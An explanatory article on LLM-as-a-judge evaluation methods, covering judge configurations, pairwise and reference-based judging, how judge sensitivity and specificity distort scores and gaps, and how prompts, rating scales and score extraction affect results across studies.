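# LLM judges: how evaluation methods are named, implemented and reported, and when their results can be compared

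## What an LLM judge is and what goes into its score

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to grade the outputs of other models. Researchers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, label data and choose between candidate answers when training a new model. Public leaderboards rely on them too.

A judge's score depends not only on the answer but also on which model graded it, what instructions that model received and how a program turned its reply into a number. These choices have no common standard. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) observe that researchers typically pick the prompt, rating scale and judge model by intuition, and warn that two studies can then reach different conclusions about the same facts.

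### Why models grade models

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key or run code against tests. A request for a travel article about Hawaii has no answer key, because thousands of different articles would satisfy it.

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words a text shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics depend heavily on surface overlap and often miss the meaning. If the reference is "The drug did not reduce mortality", the sentence "The drug did reduce mortality" contains five of its six words but states the opposite, while the correct sentence "Patients who took it died just as often" contains none of them.

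Human raters read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 raters, most of them graduate students, paid them $20 for every 20 questions, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models. A developer who tests a new version every week would have to repeat this work each time, whereas a judge model can grade the same answers at any hour and explain each verdict in writing.

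### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based judging

In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time, with a score or a label such as correct or incorrect. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, the judge receives a news article, a summary of it and one criterion, such as coherence. It returns a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a follow-up question asked for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One model's answer repeated that the money supply would increase. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the other model's answer, which described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The permitted verdicts vary from study to study. Gu and colleagues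 describe formats with two options, with a tie as a third option, and with four options, where "both good" and "both bad" replace the tie.

Pairwise comparison requires more judgments than pointwise scoring. Comparing every pair of six models on 80 questions takes 1,200 verdicts, while scoring each answer separately takes 480. With twenty models, the figures are 15,200 and 1,600. However, pointwise scoring may miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

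In reference-based judging, the judge also receives a reference answer. In a problem from the same paper, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, for a total of $280. One model answered $115 and another $295. Judging without a reference, GPT-4 called $295 correct and wrote that 100, 90 and 90 add up to 295. It got $280 when given the problem alone. On ten mathematics questions, each judged twice, once with the answers in each order, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

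The reference in that experiment was GPT-4's own answer, written beforehand in a separate call, so it could be wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, the question writers also supplied the answers. A judge model, o3-mini, checked each response against the supplied answer and allowed for equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. A judge can use a reference to assess one answer or to compare two, so a paper that reports reference-based judging still has to state whether the judging was pointwise or pairwise.

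### MT-Bench and the spread of the practice

Several groups were trying out model judges by early 2023, but a June 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues made the practice common. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories ranging from writing to mathematics. The paper's main result was that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

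On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties included, agreement was 66% and 63%. Agreement also depended on the models compared, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. These figures are for a 2023 judge and answers from 2023 models such as LLaMA-13B, and they do not carry over to another judge or task.

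### From one answer to a published number

One MT-Bench question asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, wrote such a post, and Vicuna's published MT-Bench score was 6.39 out of 10. Most of the process that turns answers like this post into a score belongs to the judge configuration, which is everything that determines a judge's verdicts: the judge model and its version, the prompt, the rating scale, the decoding settings, the score extraction, the number of calls and the rule for combining their results.

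The judge model for the 6.39 score was GPT-4. That name can cover several versions, and a provider can change the model behind it without notice. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for documenting LLM judges, therefore includes the model's family, version, size and date of access. According to the paper, some papers write only "ChatGPT". Changing the judge can change published results even when the tested models stay the same. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a combined index, replaced the judges on three of its tests with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The leading model's index score was 63. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and one rose by 2.7. The company updated another test in the same release, so the new judge may not explain the whole shift.

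The score also depends on the judge's instructions. The MT-Bench prompt for single answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and requires a short explanation before the score. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same range, 1 to 10, but lists only helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. An imaginative but muddled blog post could score well under the first prompt and badly under the second, even though a paper could describe either procedure as "rated from 1 to 10".

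Researchers also decide what else the judge receives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's version of GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents. In this version, the judge receives the task, the answer and one grading criterion, but not the document. It can therefore check whether the answer meets the criterion, but it cannot check the answer's other claims against the document.

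The scale is a separate choice. Common ranges are 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. Arithmetic can convert a score from one scale to another. For example, a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is three quarters of the way up, which corresponds to 7.75 on a scale of 1 to 10. But the same judge might not have given a 7 or 8 if it had scored on the 1 to 10 scale.

Decoding is how a model picks its words one after another. Its main setting, temperature, controls how random each pick is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely next word. MT-Bench's own code sets the judge's temperature to 0, according to *CyclicJudge* (2026). *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ran three open judges at 0.15 and three commercial ones at their providers' defaults, because the commercial interfaces did not accept 0.

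This variation matters more for single verdicts than for averages. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave the same 29 pairs of answers to two small OpenAI models fifty times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the calls differed from the majority verdict for their pair. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced this inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between calls, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs in a fixed order. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the overall alignment score moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. The two results are compatible because verdicts that flip in opposite directions largely cancel in an average. A judge model's general tendency to score high or low does not cancel in this way. On the two benchmarks in *CyclicJudge*,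 differences in this tendency between judge models contributed roughly a hundred times as much variance as the noise of a single call.

The judge replies in text, and a program has to extract the verdict. The MT-Bench prompts tell the judge to put its verdict in double square brackets, which are easy for a program to find if the judge complies. GPT-4 always did in Zheng and colleagues' test of answer order. Vicuna-13B, which they also tried as a judge, broke the format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the program takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the reply and tries once more if it finds none. This works if the judge returns only a number, as the prompt requires, but the same rule would extract a 1 from a reply such as "On a scale of 1 to 5, this deserves a 4".

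Some researchers score answers using the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible verdicts instead of its written verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a pairwise study that used the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the final score. If the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.6, that answer scores 0.6, whereas a program that reads the written verdict records a full win.

A score may come from a single judge call or from several calls combined. For pairwise verdicts, Zheng and colleagues called the judge once with the answers in each order and counted a win only when both calls agreed. Others use several judge models. Artificial Analysis describes a panel of three judges for several of its tests, but "panel" does not always mean the same procedure. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, the company draws one of the three models for each check, so each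 check receives a single verdict. On MLCR-AA, all three models grade the answer and the majority decides.

The last step is averaging over items, which is outside the judge configuration but can change the result just as much. Vicuna-13B's 6.39 is the mean of 160 scores, one for each of the two turns in 80 questions. Artificial Analysis computes two numbers from the same GDP.pdf verdicts: the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and the average share of criteria met. If there are two attempts with ten criteria each, and one meets all ten while the other meets nine, the first number is 50% and the second is 95%.

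### What a typical methods sentence leaves open

An ensemble is any procedure that combines several judge verdicts on the same item into one. The verdicts may come from different models, repeated calls to one model or different prompts, and the combination may be a vote, a mean or a weighted score.

A judge is biased when something other than the quality being judged, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers, systematically affects its verdicts. A "debiased" judge may be one whose developers swapped the order of the answers or corrected the scores for length, or one whose prompt only asks it to ignore order and length, as the MT-Bench pairwise prompt does.

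Papers use "calibration" to mean different things. Yagubyan uses it for swapping the order of answers, and Zheng and colleagues use it for checking that judges return a tie when two answers are identical. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses it for how well the tested models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, which does not concern the judge.

Methods sections often describe the judge in a sentence such as "A strong model served as judge, with positions swapped and a majority vote." That description fits at least three procedures, which can give different results. Suppose three judge models compare answers X and Y. The first prefers X in both orders, and the other two prefer whichever answer comes first. If the researchers pool all six verdicts, X wins four to two. If they combine each model's two verdicts into one and record a tie where they conflict, X gets one vote and the other two are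 ties, so the majority verdict is a tie. If they draw one order at random for each model, there is a one in four chance that both order-sensitive models are shown Y first, in which case Y wins two to one.

A reader who wants to know what the resulting number means would have to ask:

- Which model and version served as judge, on what date, and with what temperature and reasoning effort?
- What did the prompt ask for, and did the judge receive a reference answer or any source material?
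- Could the judge declare a tie?
- Did each pair go to the judge in both orders, or in one order drawn at random?
- If in both, what did the researchers record when the two verdicts conflicted?
- Who voted: several models, repeated calls to one model, or only the two orders of a single pair, which cannot produce a majority when they disagree?
- What happened to split votes and to replies that the program could not read?
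- How did ties enter the final figure: as half a win, as a loss or not at all?
- Did anyone compare this judge's verdicts with human labels on the same items?

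## What makes two judge-based results comparable

Suppose an LLM judge marks 65% of one system's answers as correct and 40% of another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a sound comparison of such results. The two numbers must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each number must be a valid measurement of its own quantity (measurement validity). The paper develops these conditions for safety tests, which report how often a system produces harmful responses, but they also apply to other evaluations.

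A reported number is an estimate of some true quantity, called its estimand. If the judge accepts 390 of a system's answers to 500 law questions, the reported number is 78%. The estimand might be the share of all similar law questions that the system would answer correctly.

### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the step from numbers to conclusions with a hypothetical medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. The claim that more patients in the first group survived is descriptive, and it is true whatever else one thinks of the trial. The claim that the new treatment would also raise three-year survival among patients outside the trial is inferential, and it needs at least a statistical test. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and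 it depends on whether three-year survival is the right standard, since the treatment might have serious side effects or cost too much for most patients.

For the two systems above, the descriptive claim is that the judge accepted more of the first system's answers. The inferential claim is that the first system answers more questions of this kind correctly, and the evaluative claim is that it is the better system.

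Inference is harder here than in the trial. Doctors can usually tell whether a patient is alive, so in the trial we only have to generalise from some patients to others. With a judge-based result, we also have to infer the truth from the judge's verdicts. The usual confidence interval accounts for the chance selection of questions but not for the judge's systematic mistakes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that testing on more tasks reduces random variation but does not remove the bias from these mistakes.

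An evaluative claim is unsound if its criterion is poor, even when the measurement is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

### When the estimands do not match

Two judge-based results are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, called the estimand, and different estimands often have the same name. Suppose a system solves a coding problem on 20% of its attempts. If a paper counts one attempt per problem, the expected success rate is 20%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them works, the expected rate is 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published safety comparison in which one rate counted a single response per request and the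 other counted a request if any of 392 responses qualified. The two GDP.pdf scores in the previous section also have different estimands, although they come from the same verdicts.

The instructions to the tested model can also change what a score measures. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. One prompt only asked the model to reconsider. Another allowed it to answer hypothetically, so a model that invented details was following instructions. The difference between these two rates would not measure how models respond to pressure, even if the judge scored every answer correctly.

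### How judge errors change a score

A judge that labels answers as correct or incorrect can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. The judged rate, meaning the share of answers that the judge accepts, therefore has two sources. The judge accepts some of the correct answers, in proportion to its sensitivity, and wrongly accepts some of the incorrect ones, in proportion to one minus its specificity:

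expected judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests, as in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*. If 10% of people have a disease, and a test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, we expect 7% of people to be true positives and 9% to be false positives, so the test would suggest that 16% are ill.

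*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge would give an expected score of 30% to a system that gets every question wrong and 90% to one that gets every question right. The expected score equals the system's true accuracy only at 75%, and is too high below that point and too low above it. Researchers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can reverse this calculation to correct a score.

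The distortion also depends on whose answers the judge is grading. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Their case concerns harmful responses, but the arithmetic is the same for correct answers. For 100 answers from each system, the expected counts are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
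| Truly correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 38 (sensitivity 0.76) | 45 (sensitivity 0.90) |
| Incorrect answers the judge accepts | 8 (specificity 0.84) | 15 (specificity 0.70) |
| Expected judged rate | 46% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are right | 80 | 80 |

The two systems are equally good, but System B appears 14 points better because the judge is stricter with A than with B. A paper could truthfully report that its judge was 80% accurate on each system, and readers would not be able to tell that the gap came from the judge.

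Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula also covers pairwise judging without ties, where the true rate is the share of questions on which people prefer system A's answer. Suppose people prefer each system half the time, and the judge agrees with them on 85% of the questions where they prefer A but 75% of those where they prefer B. A's expected win rate under this judge is 55%, so two equally good systems appear to differ.

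### Two systems in one paper

A paper that compares two systems usually tests them on the same questions with the same judge. A common defence of such comparisons is that the judge makes the same mistakes on both systems, so the mistakes cancel.

This is partly right if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. Subtracting one system's expected judged rate from the other's gives:

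judged gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor in brackets is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. When it is between 0 and 1, the better system still scores higher, but its lead shrinks. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, true rates of 80% and 50% become 78% and 60%, and a gap of 30 points becomes 18. The judge has the same error rates for both systems, but the stronger system's score falls by 2 points while the weaker system's rises by 10, because the weaker system has more incorrect answers for the judge to accept.

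According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, misclassifying patients' outcomes equally often in both groups of a trial makes a treatment look less effective than it is. Clinical researchers call this bias towards zero. By the same reasoning, a paper that finds no difference between two systems may have used a judge too inaccurate to detect one.

If the error rates differ, the judged gap contains a second term. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives it for an old and a new version of the same system:

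judged gap = true gap × Youden's index on the old version + difference in judge error

The last term is the change in sensitivity multiplied by the new version's true rate, plus the change in the false acceptance rate (one minus specificity) multiplied by the new version's share of incorrect answers. In the table above, sensitivity and the false acceptance rate are both 14 points higher for B and the true gap is zero, so the difference in judge error accounts for the entire measured gap of 14 points.

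This term is a weighted average of two differences, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The defence can therefore be used for large gaps. If we have good reason to think that neither rate differs by more than 5 points between two systems, a judged gap of 12 points has the right direction, apart from sampling error, but a gap of 3 points could come entirely from the judge.

A limit of 5 points is often too optimistic. Fiedler had two judge models assess the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw the reasoning without the final answer letter. In biology, Gemma answered 76.6% of questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The judge Mistral Large scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%, so Gemma's lead of about 5 points became a deficit of about 13. In a labelled sample, this judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses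 but only 75% of Gemma's. The second judge also put Gemma behind, by 11.5 points, so checking one judge against the other would have made the wrong conclusion look more reliable. Part of the gap between the judges' scores and the measured accuracy may come from the setup, since a model can reach the right letter through reasoning that a careful judge would reject.

Li studied a more common decision, whether a new version of a coding agent is better than the old one. Coding agents edit software on their own, and the software's tests show whether an edit worked. Li had three judges assess 20 pairs of agent versions. In 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. The judges also accepted failed edits more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same task, which alone exaggerates the benefit of an upgrade.

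In Li's tests of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring did not count. Whether this was a judge error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether the customer's problem was solved, the judge was wrong, but if good service includes following procedure, the benchmark's scoring was incomplete.

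Hiding the systems' names from the judge does not guarantee equal error rates. Li points out that a judge can treat all answers to a given task alike, whichever system wrote them, and still have different overall error rates for two systems. If the new version solves additional tasks whose solutions are hard to recognise as correct, the judge's sensitivity on that version falls.

Comparisons between prompts have the same problem, even when the tested models do not change. In a sample of 288 responses, Crayton's automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with an LLM judge, agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, these rates are uncertain, and a statistical test did not rule out that they were equal. A larger set of 300 matched cases gives clearer evidence. By the scorer's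 labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. By the reference rater's, the rise was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the study shows that the choice of scorer changed the conclusion, but not which scorer was closer to human judgment.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Based on the automatic judge's verdicts, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of them and Claude to 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human review in the same publication put the figures at 92% and 90%, which do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underrated Claude by about 11 points and o1 by 4.5. The automatic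 figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart. They accept the original paper's broader conclusion because larger internal datasets also supported it.

A judged gap can also be right by accident. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 33.4% and Qwen's was 30.8%. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored them at 72.3% and 69.8%. Both scores were more than twice the true values, but the judged gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6, which Fiedler attributes to luck. Equal error rates do not explain the match, because Youden's index for this judge was below 0.2 on both models, and equal errors would have shrunk the gap to less than a point.

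### The same system in two papers

When two papers evaluate the same system with different judges, their scores can differ even if the questions are the same. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 70%. Both judges have a sensitivity of 0.95, but one has a specificity of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The expected scores are 69.5% and 78.5%, respectively. If the paper with the higher score appeared a year later, a reader could mistake the difference for progress.

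Comparing each paper's improvement over a common baseline does not fully solve this. If a new method raises the true rate by 10 points, the first judge would show a gain of 8.5 points and the second a gain of 5.5, even if each judge has the same error rates on the baseline and the new method.

Beyer and colleagues argue that results in safety research are hard to compare because papers judge harmfulness differently. Some groups train their own classifiers to decide whether a response is harmful, some use judges that others have trained for this task, and some prompt a general model with their own instructions. Papers also differ in how much of a response the judge sees and in what counts as harmful, and the criteria have become stricter over time. A lower rate of harmful responses in a newer paper could therefore be due to a safer model or a stricter definition of harm.

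The difference between two judges' scores can depend on the model being evaluated. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used safety judges on more than five million responses from 25 models and found model-specific discrepancies of up to 24%. A single factor for converting one judge's scores to the other's would therefore correct some models' scores and distort others. The comparison does not show which judge was more accurate, since human review on that scale was not feasible.

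They recommend reporting results from several established judges, publishing the exact judge setup, and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new method. A check of that size can reveal that a judge fails badly on a new kind of output, but it is too small to establish that error rates are nearly equal. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 truly negative responses for each condition.

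Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Language is ambiguous, so a fully consistent measure of harm may be impossible, and machine learning has advanced before with flawed metrics. Image generation improved rapidly although its standard metrics often disagreed with human perception. This is a good reason to keep using imperfect judges in research, where later work can expose mistakes, but it does not help a reader decide whether a 5-point difference between two particular papers is real.

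Using the same judge in both papers would remove one source of difference, but Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a system on a benchmark's questions, the new score no longer measures what the old one did, even though the benchmark is the same. Different procedures can also measure the same thing. To assess toxic language from a system used in Canada, for example, researchers need one definition of toxicity but separate procedures for English and French. Two different judges can likewise give comparable scores if both apply the same definition and someone has shown that both are accurate on the answers in question.

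### Rankings and absolute scores

Ranking systems requires less accuracy from a judge than giving them absolute scores. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on every system, systems that are right 80%, 70% and 50% of the time get expected scores of 78%, 72% and 60%. The order is correct, but the last score is 10 points too high. A developer could use this judge to choose the best of the three systems, but not to check that a system is right at least 55% of the time before release, because the weakest system would pass.

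A ranking requires the judge's errors to be similar across all the systems it covers. Neighbouring systems are often close in quality, so small differences in judge error can change their order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared nine chatbots and found that the correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking was between 0.17 and 0.89, depending on the judge, where 1 means the same order. Even a high correlation across many systems does not establish which of two systems is better. The judges in Li's coding study had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the test results, but in eight cases their verdicts supported an upgrade that the tests could not confirm.

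Scores on a scale such as 1 to 10 are harder to treat as absolute than accuracy rates. A judged accuracy of 78% estimates a true rate that people could in principle establish by checking every answer. People can't check Vicuna-13B's 6.39 on MT-Bench in the same way unless someone first defines what an answer must do to deserve a 6. Without that definition, the score is mainly useful for comparing Vicuna-13B with other models graded under the same judge configuration, provided the judge doesn't systematically grade one of them more generously.

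## Judge model, prompt, rating scale and score extraction

Researchers can find out how much each part of a judge configuration matters by changing that part and keeping the others fixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did this in October 2026 with ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's correctness task, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, and each judge checked the answers against the reference answers. Combining the ten models with three prompts of increasing length and two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it replies) gave 60 judge designs. In two rating tasks, the judges scored about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Combining the ten models with three prompt lengths and four rating scales gave 120 designs per task. Vaugrante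 and Hagendorff compared these ratings with the average of 10 human ratings for each sentiment sentence and 15 for each toxicity sentence.

### Similar accuracy, different scores

In the correctness task, the accuracy of the 60 designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, with an average of 96.5%. However, most of the labels used to calculate accuracy came from the judges. When at least 90% of the designs gave an answer the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth, and they labelled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, so they were all counted as correct on those, even if every judge had missed the same mistake. On the 47 answers labelled by hand, where the designs disagreed most, average accuracy was 64.4%.

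Judges with nearly the same accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it marked an incorrect answer as correct. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%.

Leniency alone does not show how far a score moves, because it ignores the number of errors. On the 124 answers where almost all designs agreed, GPT-5.5 had a leniency of 0%, but it made only five errors in 744 verdicts. The total error counts for each prompt allow us to work out the effect on the score:

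| | Shortest prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Errors | 406 | 475 |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 330 | 249 |
| Correct answers rejected | 76 | 226 |
| Net effect on the judged rate | +2.1 points | +0.2 points |

Switching from the shortest judge prompt to the longest would therefore lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured accuracy by 1.9 points, although its answers stay the same. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the drop is 3.9 points. That judge wrongly rejected 4 answers in 1,200 verdicts with the shortest prompt and 54 with the longest.

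The longest prompt may also have changed what "correct" means. It told the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to mark a response as false if it contained one critical error. A response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning would fail under this rule but pass if only the final answer counted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the same label for each answer under all three prompts, so their error counts mix real mistakes with cases where the judge followed a stricter definition.

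The choice of judge model made a larger difference. Across all designs, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 208 incorrect answers and rejected 6 correct ones in 3,600 verdicts, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 65 incorrect answers and rejected 93 correct ones. Their accuracies were close, at 94.1% and 95.6%, but the same set of answers would score 6.4 percentage points higher under the Gemini judge than under the GPT judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the Gemini judge may favour answers from another Google model.

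Lowering reasoning effort from the default made almost no difference. Accuracy went from 96.5% to 96.4%, and leniency from 69.2% to 66.9%. This may be because the judges had reference answers, and comparing two answers usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. The result may not hold for judges that have to work out the correct answer themselves.

### Rating scales and prompt wording

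For the rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all scores to a scale of 1 to 7. On average, a design's mean score differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points. But with the same model and prompt, changing the scale shifted the mean toxicity score by up to 0.93 points.

Most of this effect came from one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Adding 4 converts it to the 1 to 7 scale, so a 0 becomes a 4, which the human raters' instructions described as "moderately toxic". A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0, because 0 often means "neutral", has therefore rated it moderately toxic. Judges using this scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, and longer prompts that explained each value reduced the problem. With this scale excluded, the largest shift from changing the scale was 0.29 points.

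Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the judge model the main source of variation. For toxicity, this holds only if the −3 to 3 scale is excluded. When it is included, changing the rating scale moved the mean score by 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.15 for changing the model. Excluding it reduces the average effect of the rating scale to 0.07 points.

The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, gave smaller errors on individual sentences (0.44 points) than the two seven-point scales (0.55 points). Rounding probably explains part of the difference, because the mean of 15 human ratings is often a fraction such as 3.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers cannot match.

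No model was consistently the best judge. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human raters in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but ranked ninth of ten in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0 to 100 scale. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and most judges were close to the human ratings for sentiment. Still, a claim that one model is a better judge than another may hold only for the prompt and scale tested.

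*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best scale also depends on the task. It tested small open models on ranges of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, each range had the highest correlation with human labels at least once. For example, when Gemma-2-9B rated the helpfulness of answers, the correlation was higher on a scale of 1 to 5 (0.41) than on 1 to 10 (0.38). When it rated translations, the correlation was higher on 1 to 10 (0.18) than on 1 to 5 (0.14).

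One solution is to choose the scale and the scoring rule on a labelled sample and then use them on new items. In a test with 24 combinations, Liu and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 0.187 this way, compared with 0.149 for a fixed scale of 1 to 5 and only slightly above the 0.181 for a fixed scale of 1 to 10. The best choice in hindsight would have reached 0.257, so the labelled sample did not reliably identify the best setting.

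Longer instructions do not always help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, agreement with the human raters improved as the prompts became more detailed. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, however, a version of the default prompt with rubric-style wording did worse than the default in all 12 cases, and the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.23. A version with more critical wording was also worse on average, but it raised one model's correlation on translations by 0.30.

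Some researchers replace the numerical scale with labels such as "yes" and "no". In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when it had to choose between similar and dissimilar. These replies do not quite contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of the scale, but they become 0.5 and 0 when converted to a scale of 0 to 1.

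Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components of five open models affected the verdict, to find where the inconsistency arises. Ratings and labels relied on many of the same components in the middle and late layers, while other components near the end turned the assessment into a number or a word. They conclude that the assessment itself is fairly stable and that the inconsistency comes mostly from this last stage. Their tracing method recovered nearly all of the effect in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, but almost none for Gemma-3-12B on two tasks.

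### From the judge's reply to a score

The simplest score is the grade the judge writes, which at temperature 0 should be the most likely one. But the model assigns a probability to every grade, and using only the most likely grade discards most of this information.

G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, uses all the grades. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the judge model first writes a list of evaluation steps for the task. A program then reads the probability of each grade, multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results:

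score = (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

The division is necessary because the model may assign some probability to words that are not grades. Liu and colleagues call the most likely grade a hard score and the probability-weighted mean a soft score. The two can give different results, as in this invented example with three answers:

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
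|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Most likely grade | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 4.10 | 3.45 | 3.65 |

With the most likely grade, Z wins and X and Y tie. With the weighted mean, X wins, followed by Z and then Y.

Researchers can also convert scores to a scale of 0 to 1 in different ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides the score by the highest grade, which turns X's 4.10 into 0.82. If researchers instead set the lowest grade to 0 and the highest to 1, X gets 0.775.

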